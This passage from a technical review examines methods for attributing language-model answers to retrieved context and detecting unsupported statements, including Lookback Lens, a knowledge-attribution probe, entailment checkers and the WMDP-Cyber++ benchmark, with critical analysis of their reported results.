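3. The model merges the question and its answer into one statement, such as "The capital of France is Paris."
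4. The model reads only the top-scoring text and replies yes or no to whether one can conclude that the statement is true. Its probability of replying "yes" is the verification score.

The selected text consisted of single sentences for Natural Questions and whole documents for HotpotQA, as in the experiment on shortening the context. The baseline applied the same question to the whole context.

The measure was AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen accurate answer gets a higher verification score than a randomly chosen inaccurate one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. The table shows the reported change from the baseline.

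| Sentences selected | HotpotQA | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +5.0% | not tested |
| 2 | +3.3% | not tested |
| 4 | +1.4% | +2.5% |
| 8 | +1.5% | +4.8% |
| 16 | +1.2% | +3.3% |
| 32 | not tested | +1.4% |
| 64 | not tested | +1.2% |
| 128 | not tested | −0.4% |

Selecting text helped in all but one setting, though the AUC was only about 0.56 to 0.66 on HotpotQA and 0.66 to 0.74 on Natural Questions. Even with the best selection, the model was poor at judging its HotpotQA answers, so the paper's claim that ContextCite can "greatly improve" verification is too strong.

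The best HotpotQA result came with one sentence selected, so the model read only a single document, although these questions require information from more than one. A model judging strictly by that document would have to reject many correct answers for lack of evidence. Llama-3-8B may have supplied the missing facts from memory or judged how plausible the statement seemed given the most relevant document. In either case, the score probably did not measure support alone.

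This experiment also lacked a comparison with a similarity search, so some of the gain may come just from giving a small model a shorter context. The target was whether the answer was accurate, which can differ from whether the context supports it.

### Lookback Lens: attention to the context or to the answer

In *Lookback Lens*, Chuang, Qiu and colleagues (2024) reasoned that a model inventing details may attend less to the context and more to what it has just written. They proposed a detector based on this idea, which does not require removing parts of the context.

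For each attention head $h$ in layer $\ell$, they compare the average weight on the $N$ context tokens with the average weight on the $t-1$ tokens of the answer so far:

$$A_{\text{context}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\alpha_i, \qquad A_{\text{new}} = \frac{1}{t-1}\sum_{j=N+1}^{N+t-1}\alpha_j$$

$$\text{LR}_t^{\ell,h} = \frac{A_{\text{context}}}{A_{\text{context}} + A_{\text{new}}}$$

This lookback ratio is near 1 if the head attends mainly to the context and near 0 if it attends mainly to the answer. At the first token there is no answer yet, so *LEMON* (2026) sets the average attention to the answer to zero.

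The ratio compares average attention per token, so it also depends on length. Suppose a head gives 60% of its weight to 1,000 context tokens and the rest to the answer so far. The ratio is 0.03 when the answer has 20 tokens and 0.13 when it has 100. A statement late in an answer can therefore have a higher ratio than an early one even though the head divides its attention the same way.

Llama-2-7B has 1,024 heads, which give 1,024 ratios per token. The detector averages each ratio over the tokens of a statement to get a vector $\bar{v}$, and then applies logistic regression:

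$$P(\text{supported}) = \sigma(w^\top \bar{v} + b)$$

Here $\sigma$ converts any number into a probability, and training sets the weights $w$ and the constant $b$. Like AT2, the method learns one coefficient per head, but from labels of whether the text is accurate to the context rather than from removals.

The labels came from GPT-4o, which marked the inaccurate parts of 1,000 news summaries and 2,655 answers to Natural Questions. It labeled 49.6% of the summaries and 67.8% of the answers as correct. In a check of 70 summaries, human judges agreed with its labels 97% of the time.

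The researchers then trained the detector on one task and tested it on the other. Its input was either a whole span that GPT-4o had marked as accurate or inaccurate, or an eight-token window, which could contain both accurate and inaccurate text. The table shows the AUC.

| Detector | Spans, answers to summaries | Spans, summaries to answers | Windows, answers to summaries | Windows, summaries to answers |
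|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookback Lens | 0.853 | 0.820 | 0.661 | 0.660 |
| Classifier on the model's internal state at layer 28 | 0.836 | 0.847 | 0.577 | 0.588 |
| Entailment model trained on the same data | 0.551 | 0.710 | 0.530 | 0.649 |
| Entailment model trained on 731,000 other examples | 0.766 | 0.586 | 0.571 | 0.618 |

Lookback Lens beat both entailment models in every column. The window results are modest, at 0.66, but they are more realistic because a detector in use does not know in advance where an invented detail begins and ends. Within a single task, the classifier on the internal state did much better on windows than Lookback Lens, scoring 0.973 against 0.871 on answers and 0.952 against 0.853 on summaries. The attention ratios thus carry over better to new tasks, but the internal state is a better signal for a developer who has labelled examples of the task at hand.

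Lookback Lens lost its lead over entailment models when Chuang and colleagues used the detectors to guide generation. The model sampled eight continuations at a time, and the detector chose the one it rated most likely to be accurate. On a new set of news summaries, this raised the share of accurate summaries from 49.0% to 58.6% with Lookback Lens and to 59.0% with the larger entailment model. On Natural Questions, both raised accuracy from 71.2% to 74.2%.

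The detector also transferred, with some loss, to a larger model. Llama-2-13B has 1,600 heads, so the researchers fitted a linear regression to convert its heads' ratios into those of the 7B model. The transferred detector's cross-task AUC was 0.735 on summaries and 0.782 on answers, compared with 0.840 and 0.843 for a detector trained on the 13B model.

The learned weights only partly support the original idea. In some heads, accurate text went with more attention to the context, but in others it went with more attention to the answer. A detector limited to the 100 most important heads of the first kind scored about 0.75 in both directions, well below the full detector. Chuang and colleagues suggest that heads of the second kind may keep the answer consistent with itself.

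Two later papers refine the comparison between context and answer. *Detecting Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Semantic-level Internal Reasoning Graph* (2026) traces influence between fragments of text and finds that invented fragments depend more on the preceding fragment of the answer. *TPA* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) divides each token's probability among seven sources, including the question, the retrieved text, earlier tokens and the feed-forward blocks. It then groups the results by part of speech, so the detector can treat a noun differently from a preposition.

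None of these signals measures support directly. A model that misreads passage A must attend to it, so the ratios for "1987" could look like those for a correct date. The training labels include misreadings, and a classifier may learn some other sign of them, but the lookback ratio by itself gives no reason to expect that it will.

### A probe that separates memory from context

In *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026) trained a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal state, to tell whether the model took an answer from the context or from knowledge stored in its weights.

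Training such a probe requires examples in which the true source is known. Brink and colleagues built a dataset called AttriWiki from Wikipedia passages and the names in them. They prompted the model for each name in three ways without the passage. If any attempt succeeded, they deleted the name from the passage so that the model had to recall it. If all three failed, they left the name in place and deleted a different one, so that the model had to take the name from the passage. Each prompt ended with a cue for the model to complete, such as "The [description] is called".

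The main version of the probe blends the internal states $h_\ell$ of all the layers, using learned weights $\alpha_\ell$ that add up to 1, and applies logistic regression:

$$\bar{h} = \sum_{\ell}\alpha_\ell h_\ell, \qquad P(\text{memory}) = \sigma(w^\top \bar{h} + b)$$

On three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, its F1 was 0.91 to 0.92 at the first token of the answer and 0.94 to 0.96 at the last token of the name. Classifiers given only the passage's text reached 0.65 to 0.67, so the wording accounts for part of this performance, but far from all of it.

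The probe was also 92% to more than 99% accurate on two other sets of questions. In one set, every question came with a paragraph containing an answer that the model did not know, and in the other, no question came with a paragraph. These tests were easy, however, because a probe that only detected whether there was a paragraph would have done just as well.

Brink and colleagues therefore ran harder tests. When they paired facts the model knew with irrelevant paragraphs, the probe still attributed 92% of the answers to memory. But when the irrelevant paragraph contained the answer's exact words, the probe's score fell to 0.724. A more complex probe fell to 0.541, close to guessing. Both probes had apparently learned in part to detect whether the answer appears in the prompt, the same feature that distinguishes the two classes in AttriWiki.

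When the model could answer without the paragraph and the paragraph also supported the answer, the probe attributed 87.1% of answers to the context. Brink and colleagues conclude that models rely much more on the context than on memory when both are available. But the true source of these answers is unknown, and the probe may instead be detecting that the answer appears in the text.

If this conclusion is right, the probe and a leave-one-out test can disagree without either being wrong. A model might take "Berlin" from the document but also be able to recall it if the document were missing. The probe would then attribute the answer to the context, while leave-one-out would give the document a score near zero. A developer can use the probe to see how the model produced this answer and leave-one-out to predict what would happen without the document.

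The probe does not check whether an answer is correct, but errors were more common when the model used the wrong source. They were up to about 70% more common when it relied on an irrelevant paragraph instead of its memory, and about 30% more common when it relied on memory although only the paragraph had the answer. The model still made many errors when it used the right source, as one would expect if models also misread text.

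Each model needs its own probe, and the method works best for short factual answers that contain a name. In *The Attribution Blind Spot*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) also compare a model's internal states with and without the context, but they claim only to detect whether the material was in the model's training data. They say their method does not certify which source a particular answer used.

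### Comparison with entailment checkers

An entailment checker needs only the statement and the documents, so influence-based detectors are worth using for this task only if they are more accurate or need less compute.

The closest comparison so far is by Bouke (2026), in *Sentence-Level Context Sensitivity as a Training-Free Detector of Unsupported Content*. His detector measures how much the whole context raises the average log-probability of a sentence's tokens:

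$$\text{gap}(y) = \frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t}\log\frac{P_C(y_t)}{P_0(y_t)}$$

Here $P_C(y_t)$ is the probability of token $t$ of the sentence $y$ with the full context, and $P_0(y_t)$ is its probability with no context. Both probabilities are also conditioned on the answer up to that token. The detector flags sentences with a small gap. It needs two forward passes for the whole answer and no training. Removing the entire context also handles repeated evidence, because all five pages in the release-date example are removed together.

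The main test used 600 responses from RAGTruth, a benchmark in which human annotators marked the unsupported text in summaries, answers and descriptions of data. The responses had 4,191 sentences, of which 534 contained unsupported text. Bouke calculated the gap with six different models, which had 1.5 to 14 billion parameters.

| Method | Result on RAGTruth |
|---|---|
| Gap alone | AUC of 0.717 to 0.745, depending on the model |
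| Gap and related scores in a trained classifier | AUC of 0.773 |
| General entailment model; ContextCite | Less accurate than the gap |
| Trained fact-checkers that read one chunk at a time | About as accurate as the gap |
| Trained fact-checker that reads the full context | More accurate |
| 14-billion-parameter model asked about each sentence | More accurate |

The best support checkers therefore performed best, and adding the gap to their scores did not help. A checker that reads the full context has an advantage when a statement combines two passages. In the example about who is taller, neither passage alone entails the conclusion, so a checker that reads them separately would reject it.

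The gap's advantage is that it takes less compute. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, it used about one forty-seventh as much as the 14-billion-parameter judge. Much of the difference comes from using a smaller model and from scoring every sentence in the same two passes. The judge needs a separate prompt for each sentence, and RAGTruth answers averaged about seven sentences. A developer could reduce the difference by choosing a smaller judge or by asking it about several sentences at once, though this might make it less accurate.

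None of the six models had written the answers, so the gap measures how much the context would make another model expect the sentence, and shows only indirectly what influenced the model that wrote it. The method can therefore be used on text from closed models, but the result may not apply to influence scores taken from the model that wrote the answer.

Eliav, Cattan and colleagues (2025), in *CLATTER*, improved entailment checking by having a language model split a statement into smaller claims, look for evidence for each, and combine the verdicts. The labels used to score detectors are also imperfect. According to *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026), the RAGTruth annotators missed many unsupported spans, so a detector that correctly flags one is marked wrong. This would lower the scores of the most sensitive detectors most.

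### False alarms on correct statements

A detector with an AUC of 0.77 might catch about 70% of unsupported sentences while flagging about 30% of supported ones. On Bouke's RAGTruth sample, that would mean about 370 correct flags and 1,100 false ones. Bouke chose half the answers for containing at least one error, so errors were more common in the sample than they would be in ordinary use, where an even larger share of the flags would probably be false.

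Some false alarms come from facts that the model learned in training. If the model can name the capital of Germany without the retrieved text, "Berlin" gets a gap close to zero, and the detector flags a correct and supported answer. Bouke found that the gap worked worst on questions with short answers, which the model that calculates it can often answer without the context. Using a model that has learned fewer facts would reduce these false alarms. Checking only the flagged sentences again, against the full context, would also reduce them and would take less compute than checking every sentence, but it would still miss misreadings that the detector did not flag.

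The second check does not help if the fact is correct but missing from the documents. If the model adds that Berlin lies on the River Spree and no document mentions the river, an entailment checker will flag the claim, correctly by its own standard. *Faithfulness-Aware Uncertainty Quantification for Fact-Checking the Output of Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2025) calls a claim faithful if the retrieved documents entail it and factual if established knowledge supports it. A claim can meet either standard without the other. For example, a claim that repeats a document's mistake is faithful but not factual.

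Whether the flag on the River Spree counts as a false alarm depends on what the system is for. Brink and colleagues mention that Air Canada had to pay a customer whom its chatbot had misled about refunds for bereavement fares. An airline has good reason to block any statement about fares that its own policy does not contain, even if the statement seems plausible. For a general question about Berlin, it would be more useful to keep the sentence and mark it as not found in the documents.

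## WMDP-Cyber++: attribution when the model already knows the answer

Removing a passage from the context does not remove what the model learned in training. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 0.90 with a certain passage and 0.30 without it. The passage's leave-one-out score is then 1.10. If the model learns the fact in further training, the probabilities might become 0.95 and 0.88, and the score would fall to 0.08. The passage would then look almost irrelevant, even though it still states the fact.

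Knowledge stored in the model's weights therefore has much the same effect as the duplicate pages in the release-date example, except that the evaluator can't delete it. Trinh and colleagues built a dataset, WMDP-Cyber++, to test for this problem. It has 1,987 multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity, each with six passages. Three come from material the researchers used to train the model further, and three come from material they did not.

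### How the dataset was built

The questions come from WMDP, a benchmark that measures whether a model has hazardous knowledge. Researchers often use it to test "unlearning", which means making a model forget something. WMDP supplies a "forget" collection of texts for the model to unlearn and a "retain" collection that it should still know afterwards. According to *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025), both cybersecurity collections consist of text from GitHub, gathered with different keywords.

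Trinh and colleagues used the collections for the opposite purpose. They fine-tuned each model on the retain collection and kept the forget collection out of the training. They then built a context for each question:

1. Split both collections into passages of 500 tokens.
2. Search each collection for the ten passages most similar to the question and its correct answer.
3. Have GPT-4o rate these passages for relevance from 0 to 10, and keep the best three from each collection.
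4. Shuffle the six passages and have GPT-4o join them into one readable document, with markers that show where each passage begins.

Of the six passages, the fine-tuned model has already seen only the three from the retain collection. Fine-tuning raised accuracy without any context from 42.2% to 76.6% for Llama-3-8B and from 53.8% to 96.8% for Qwen3-8B. Random guessing would give 25%. The third model was Qwen3-32B.

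The researchers tested ContextCite, AttriBoT, TracLLM and TokenShapley. They had not developed any of these methods, which makes this one of the few independent comparisons.

### TokenShapley

*TokenShapley* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) traces single words of an answer, such as a name or a year, to single tokens of the context. It stores each context token with a vector representing the text before it in the same sentence. To trace an answer token, it calculates the vector for the text before that token and looks for the most similar stored vectors.

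In the bridge example, the model's answer is "The bridge opened in 1987", and passage A contains "The bridge closed for repairs in 1987". Passage A gets credit because the same year follows similar text in both. If the model had worked out the correct year, 1933, no passage would get credit for the "33", because those digits appear nowhere in the context.

The method divides credit using Shapley values. The players are the stored tokens, and the payoff is 1 if the most similar of them is the token in the answer, and 0 otherwise. Five pages with the same date would get 0.2 each if their tokens were the closest matches. A similar context followed by a different token can get a negative value. With this simple payoff, exact Shapley values can be computed in time proportional to the number of context tokens. A more general version lets several stored tokens vote.

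However, the payoff does not involve the probability the language model assigns to its answer. The Shapley values divide credit fairly for the predictions of a similarity search, which may have little to do with what influenced the model.

In its own tests, TokenShapley did best where human annotators had marked the source. On QuoteSum, a dataset of 1,319 examples, it found the marked passage in 91% to 93% of cases. The best rival reached 76% to 84% when Xiao and colleagues ran it, but its developers reported about 90% for two of the three models, so TokenShapley's real advantage may be only about two points. These comparisons did not include ContextCite. On Natural Questions, where the marked evidence is the passage containing the answer, TokenShapley had an F1 of 0.417, and ContextCite, using 256 removals, had 0.412.

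The ranking changed when the measure was log-probability drop. On news summaries by Llama-3.1-8B, removing the sentences TokenShapley chose lowered the log-probability by 1.01, compared with 1.38 for ContextCite with 64 removals.

### Sufficiency and necessity

Trinh and colleagues measure how passages affect the model's accuracy instead of the probability of its answer. For a method's $k$ highest-scoring passages, they calculate

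$$\text{sufficiency} = \frac{a_{\text{top}} - a_{\text{none}}}{a_{\text{full}} - a_{\text{none}}}, \qquad \text{necessity} = \frac{a_{\text{full}} - a_{\text{rest}}}{a_{\text{full}} - a_{\text{none}}}$$

Here $a_{\text{none}}$ is the accuracy without context, $a_{\text{full}}$ with all six passages, $a_{\text{top}}$ with only the top $k$ passages, and $a_{\text{rest}}$ with only the rest. All four are accuracies of the base model, before fine-tuning.

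Suppose the base model answers 40% of questions correctly without context, 60% with all six passages, 55% with only the top passage, and 50% with only the other five. Sufficiency is 15 ÷ 20 = 0.75, and necessity is 10 ÷ 20 = 0.5. The combined score is their geometric mean, $\sqrt{0.75 \times 0.5}$, or 0.61.

The combined score is zero if either part is zero, so repeated evidence is a problem here too. In the release-date example, no page is necessary because each is sufficient on its own, so even a perfect method would score zero at $k = 1$.

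### Ranking stability

The researchers also compare each method's ranking of the passages before and after fine-tuning. They use rank-biased overlap, which gives most weight to the top of the list:

$$\text{RBO} = (1-\rho)\sum_{d}\rho^{\,d-1}A_d$$

$A_d$ is the share of the first $d$ passages that the two lists have in common. The main results use $\rho = 0.5$, so the top-ranked passage accounts for half of the score. If fine-tuning only swaps the first two of six passages, the overlap falls to 0.48. Two random orders of six passages average about 0.31.

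### Separating familiar passages from new ones

The last measure is the share of passages that a method correctly labels as familiar or new. The paper gives one overall figure, whereas an earlier poster by Trinh, Zhu and Szyller, *Disentangling In-Weight and In-Context Learning for Contributive Attribution*, gives a separate precision value for each label.

None of the four methods produces such labels, so the researchers derived them from the scores. For AttriBoT and TokenShapley, they set negative scores to zero and labelled a passage new if it had at least an equal share of the total, which is one sixth for six passages. For example, scores of 2.0, 1.2, 0.6, 0.2, 0 and −0.1 add up to 4.0 after the negative score is set to zero. The first two passages have shares of 0.50 and 0.30, so they count as new, and the other four count as familiar. The rule for ContextCite and TracLLM also depends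 on how well the model can answer without context.

Both rules treat a low score as a sign that the model had already learned the material. But an irrelevant passage also gets a low score, and the rules would label it as familiar even if it was new to the model. They would also label the top passage as new whenever its score is positive, however small.

### The results

The table shows the combined score for sufficiency and necessity.

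| Model | Passages selected | ContextCite | TokenShapley | AttriBoT | TracLLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 1 | 0.38 | 0.16 | 0.31 | 0.61 |
| Llama-3-8B | 2 | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| Llama-3-8B | 3 | 0.56 | 0.13 | 0.43 | 0.53 |
| Qwen3-8B | 1 | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.41 | 0.62 |
| Qwen3-8B | 2 | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| Qwen3-8B | 3 | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.42 | 0.65 |
| Qwen3-32B | 1 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.46 |
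| Qwen3-32B | 2 | 0.29 | 0.33 | 0.23 | 0.55 |
| Qwen3-32B | 3 | 0.38 | 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.66 |

TracLLM scored highest in seven of the nine settings. The two exceptions were both on Llama-3-8B, where AttriBoT led with two passages and ContextCite led with three.

Ranking stability was low for every method, at 0.34 to 0.56. TracLLM was the least stable overall, at 0.34 to 0.37, barely above the 0.31 expected from random orders. Its ranking before fine-tuning is therefore almost useless for predicting its ranking afterwards.

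It is less clear that the new knowledge caused the change in rankings. The researchers did not report how much the rankings would change after fine-tuning on unrelated text, or between two runs of the same method on the same model. ContextCite randomly chooses what to remove, so its rankings can differ between runs even if the model stays the same. If the six passages have similar effects, small disturbances could also reorder them.

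The change in the scores themselves is clearer evidence. After fine-tuning, the scores from ContextCite, AttriBoT and TracLLM shifted lower, as expected if the models needed the context less. TokenShapley's scores changed only slightly, which is consistent with it not using the probability of the answer.

Separation stayed near chance throughout. The best result was 0.52, by TokenShapley on Llama-3-8B, compared with 0.50 for always giving the same label. On the two smaller models, trying every possible score cutoff did no better.

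### Each measure favours methods that resemble it

Trinh and colleagues also calculated the top-k log-probability drop and the LDS for three models on five ordinary datasets, which gives 15 comparisons for each measure. AttriBoT had the largest top-1 drop in 12 of them, and ContextCite had the highest LDS in all 15, including 0.97 on TyDi QA with Llama-3-8B.

Trinh and colleagues argue that the measures favour these methods, because AttriBoT approximates the leave-one-out scores that determine the top-1 drop, and ContextCite fits its weights to random removals like those in the LDS. Leave-one-out's advantage shrinks when the evaluator removes more passages at once. With five passages removed, ContextCite led or tied in 11 of the 15 comparisons.

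The same objection applies to the new measures, which favour TracLLM. Sufficiency at $k = 1$ is the single-passage test with accuracy in place of probability, and necessity is leave-one-out with the same change. The version of TracLLM compared here combines only these two tests, without the Shapley values that Wang and colleagues included.

Human-marked evidence instead favours methods that find supporting text, which helps explain why TokenShapley did better in its own tests. But its scores here may also be low because Trinh and colleagues changed the method. They take the vectors from the last layer of the language model and discard negative values, whereas Xiao and colleagues calculate the vectors with an embedding model.

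Tests with planted text favour methods that find whatever text can produce the attacker's answer, even if the attacker repeats it. These tests largely avoid the problem of knowledge stored in the model's weights, because a model rarely gives the planted false answer without the attack. Good results on planted text are therefore weak evidence of how well a method handles facts the model already knows.

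Trinh and colleagues conclude from the different rankings that likelihood measures miss part of attribution quality. This may be true, but they report the likelihood measures on ordinary datasets and the accuracy measures on WMDP-Cyber++, so the rankings could differ because the questions and passages differ. Calculating all the measures on WMDP-Cyber++ would show whether that is the reason.

One result also suggests a problem with the likelihood comparison. On TyDi QA with Llama-3-8B, the top-1 drop was 64.23 for ContextCite and 38.94 for AttriBoT. The paper's formula for AttriBoT is exact leave-one-out, which no other method can beat on this measure if both score the same passages and answers. Either the researchers used an approximation that missed many important passages, or the two methods scored different passages or answers.

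### How many questions the context helped with

Sufficiency and necessity both divide by the accuracy that the full context adds. If this gain is tiny, changing a few answers can change the scores a lot. Trinh and colleagues do not report the gain, but it can be estimated from their results.

If the six passages raise the number of correct answers by $g$, every sufficiency and necessity score is a whole number divided by $g$. On Llama-3-8B, all 18 scores for ContextCite, AttriBoT and TracLLM are multiples of 1/8, rounded to two decimals, so $g$ was very likely 8. On Qwen3-8B, all 24 scores for the four methods are multiples of 1/43, and no smaller denominator fits, so $g$ was probably 43.

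If the researchers used all 1,987 questions, the context improved accuracy by only about 0.4 percentage points on Llama-3-8B and 2.2 on Qwen3-8B. On Qwen3-32B, some scores differ by 0.01, which requires a gain of more than 50 questions. The gain should be the same for every method, but TokenShapley's scores on Llama-3-8B are not multiples of one eighth, as the other methods' scores are, so they may come from a separate run.

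The gain on Llama-3-8B is only eight questions, so the differences there mean very little. Removing TracLLM's top passage gave a necessity of 0.75 (six questions), while removing its top two gave only 0.38 (three questions). Removing more evidence should normally do more harm, so this looks like noise, although the second passage might have been misleading. TracLLM's lead on the Qwen models is more convincing because it is large and appears in all six settings.

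Such small gains are plausible because many of the passages probably don't help answer the questions. *SHRED* (2026), an unlearning paper, searched the forget collection for long words from each correct answer and found at least one for only 46.1% of the WMDP cybersecurity questions.

Even these matches were often accidental, and only one of the five that the paper examined was relevant. For example, one question asks where to place a canary, a value that reveals tampering with a program's memory. The correct answer contains the word "address", but the matching text was about the MAC addresses of network cards. The paper estimates that the collection teaches the answers to about 10% to 15% of the questions, though five examples are little evidence for this. Another question asks for the output of a short program, which a model has to work out rather than look up.

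The new passages in WMDP-Cyber++ come from this collection. The procedure keeps the three that GPT-4o rates highest, with no minimum rating, so every question gets three new passages even if none is useful. The familiar passages come from the retain collection, which *SHRED* did not check in this way.

### What the fine-tuned models learned

The test also assumes that the models learned the content of the familiar passages from fine-tuning. The large rise in accuracy shows that they learned something relevant to the questions, but not necessarily from those passages.

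General GitHub text in the context apparently raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy by about two percentage points, so it would be surprising if training on the same kind of text had raised it by 43. Trinh and colleagues say the questions and correct answers used for the separation measure came from the training data. If the models trained on those questions and answers, they could have memorized the answers without learning the content of the passages. This remains uncertain because the paper mentions only the retain collection when describing the fine-tuning.

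If the model had memorized the answers, it could answer without either the familiar passages or the new ones. Removing either kind would then have little effect, so the two would be almost impossible to separate.

The choice of questions creates a similar problem even if the models did learn from the passages. The separation measure includes only questions that the fine-tuned model answers correctly without context but the base model does not, so the fine-tuned model needs none of the six passages to answer them correctly. A new passage can still raise the probability of the right answer, but an accurate removal method may reasonably score both kinds of passage near zero.

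The near-chance results show that these scores cannot label passages by whether the model trained on them. The results are much weaker evidence that the methods fail to measure influence. A fairer test would use questions that the model can answer only by combining a familiar fact with a new one. The passage with the new fact should then score high, and the passage with the familiar fact should score low.

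Both collections are also public text from GitHub, and the models may have seen some of it in their original training, so "new" means only that the passage was absent from the fine-tuning. Invented facts would give more control over what a model already knows. *SHRED* uses a dataset of questions about fictitious authors, whom a model is unlikely to know about unless someone trains it on them.

### Whether a low score is a mistake

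According to Trinh and colleagues, a faithful method should give a passage the same importance whether or not the model already knows its content. This conflicts with the usual definition of influence, under which a passage should score near zero if removing it leaves the answer just as likely.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues accept this consequence. They say that when a model makes a statement using knowledge from its training, context attribution should not attribute that statement to any part of the context.

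Trinh and colleagues reply that a passage can contribute through its text or through the knowledge it contains, and that removal tests measure only the first. The distinction is useful, but the idea of support already covers a passage that contains the right knowledge without changing the answer.

Attribution is harder when the model could have used either the passage or its memory. Neither a removal test nor Brink and colleagues' probe can show for certain which one it used.

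When researchers have the model both with and without the extra training, they can at least divide the credit. In the example at the start of this section, the answer has a probability of 0.30 with neither the passage nor the training, 0.90 with only the passage, 0.88 with only the training, and 0.95 with both. The Shapley value of the passage is the average of what it adds in the two cases:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[(0.90 - 0.30) + (0.95 - 0.88)\bigr] = 0.335$$

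The training gets credit for the remaining 0.315 of the 0.65 total gain. This split gives the passage substantial credit even though removing it from the fine-tuned model's context has little effect. Trinh and colleagues have the models needed for this calculation but do not do it. A developer usually can't do it, because there is no copy of a commercial model that lacks just one fact.

### Tests on other models

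Researchers can also test where an answer came from by adding a false statement to the context that contradicts what the model knows, then asking about it. If the model repeats the false statement, the answer probably came from the context, and if it gives the answer it learned in training, it probably relied on memory. Brink and colleagues' probe reached an F1 of 0.77 to 0.81 on three models in a test of this kind. An earlier probe, designed specifically for such conflicts, reached 0.64 to 0.76. These results may not carry over to the ordinary case, where the passage agrees with the model's memory, because the model may handle contradictions differently.

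The largest model in the WMDP-Cyber++ test has 32 billion parameters, and the test requires access to its weights. Evaluations of closed models often do not measure what influences a model's answers. *ATTRICITE* (2026), for example, includes GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, two of the smaller commercial models. It uses 299 test cases to measure how often a model identifies the source originally cited in a published text. A model can do this well by recognizing which source fits the text.
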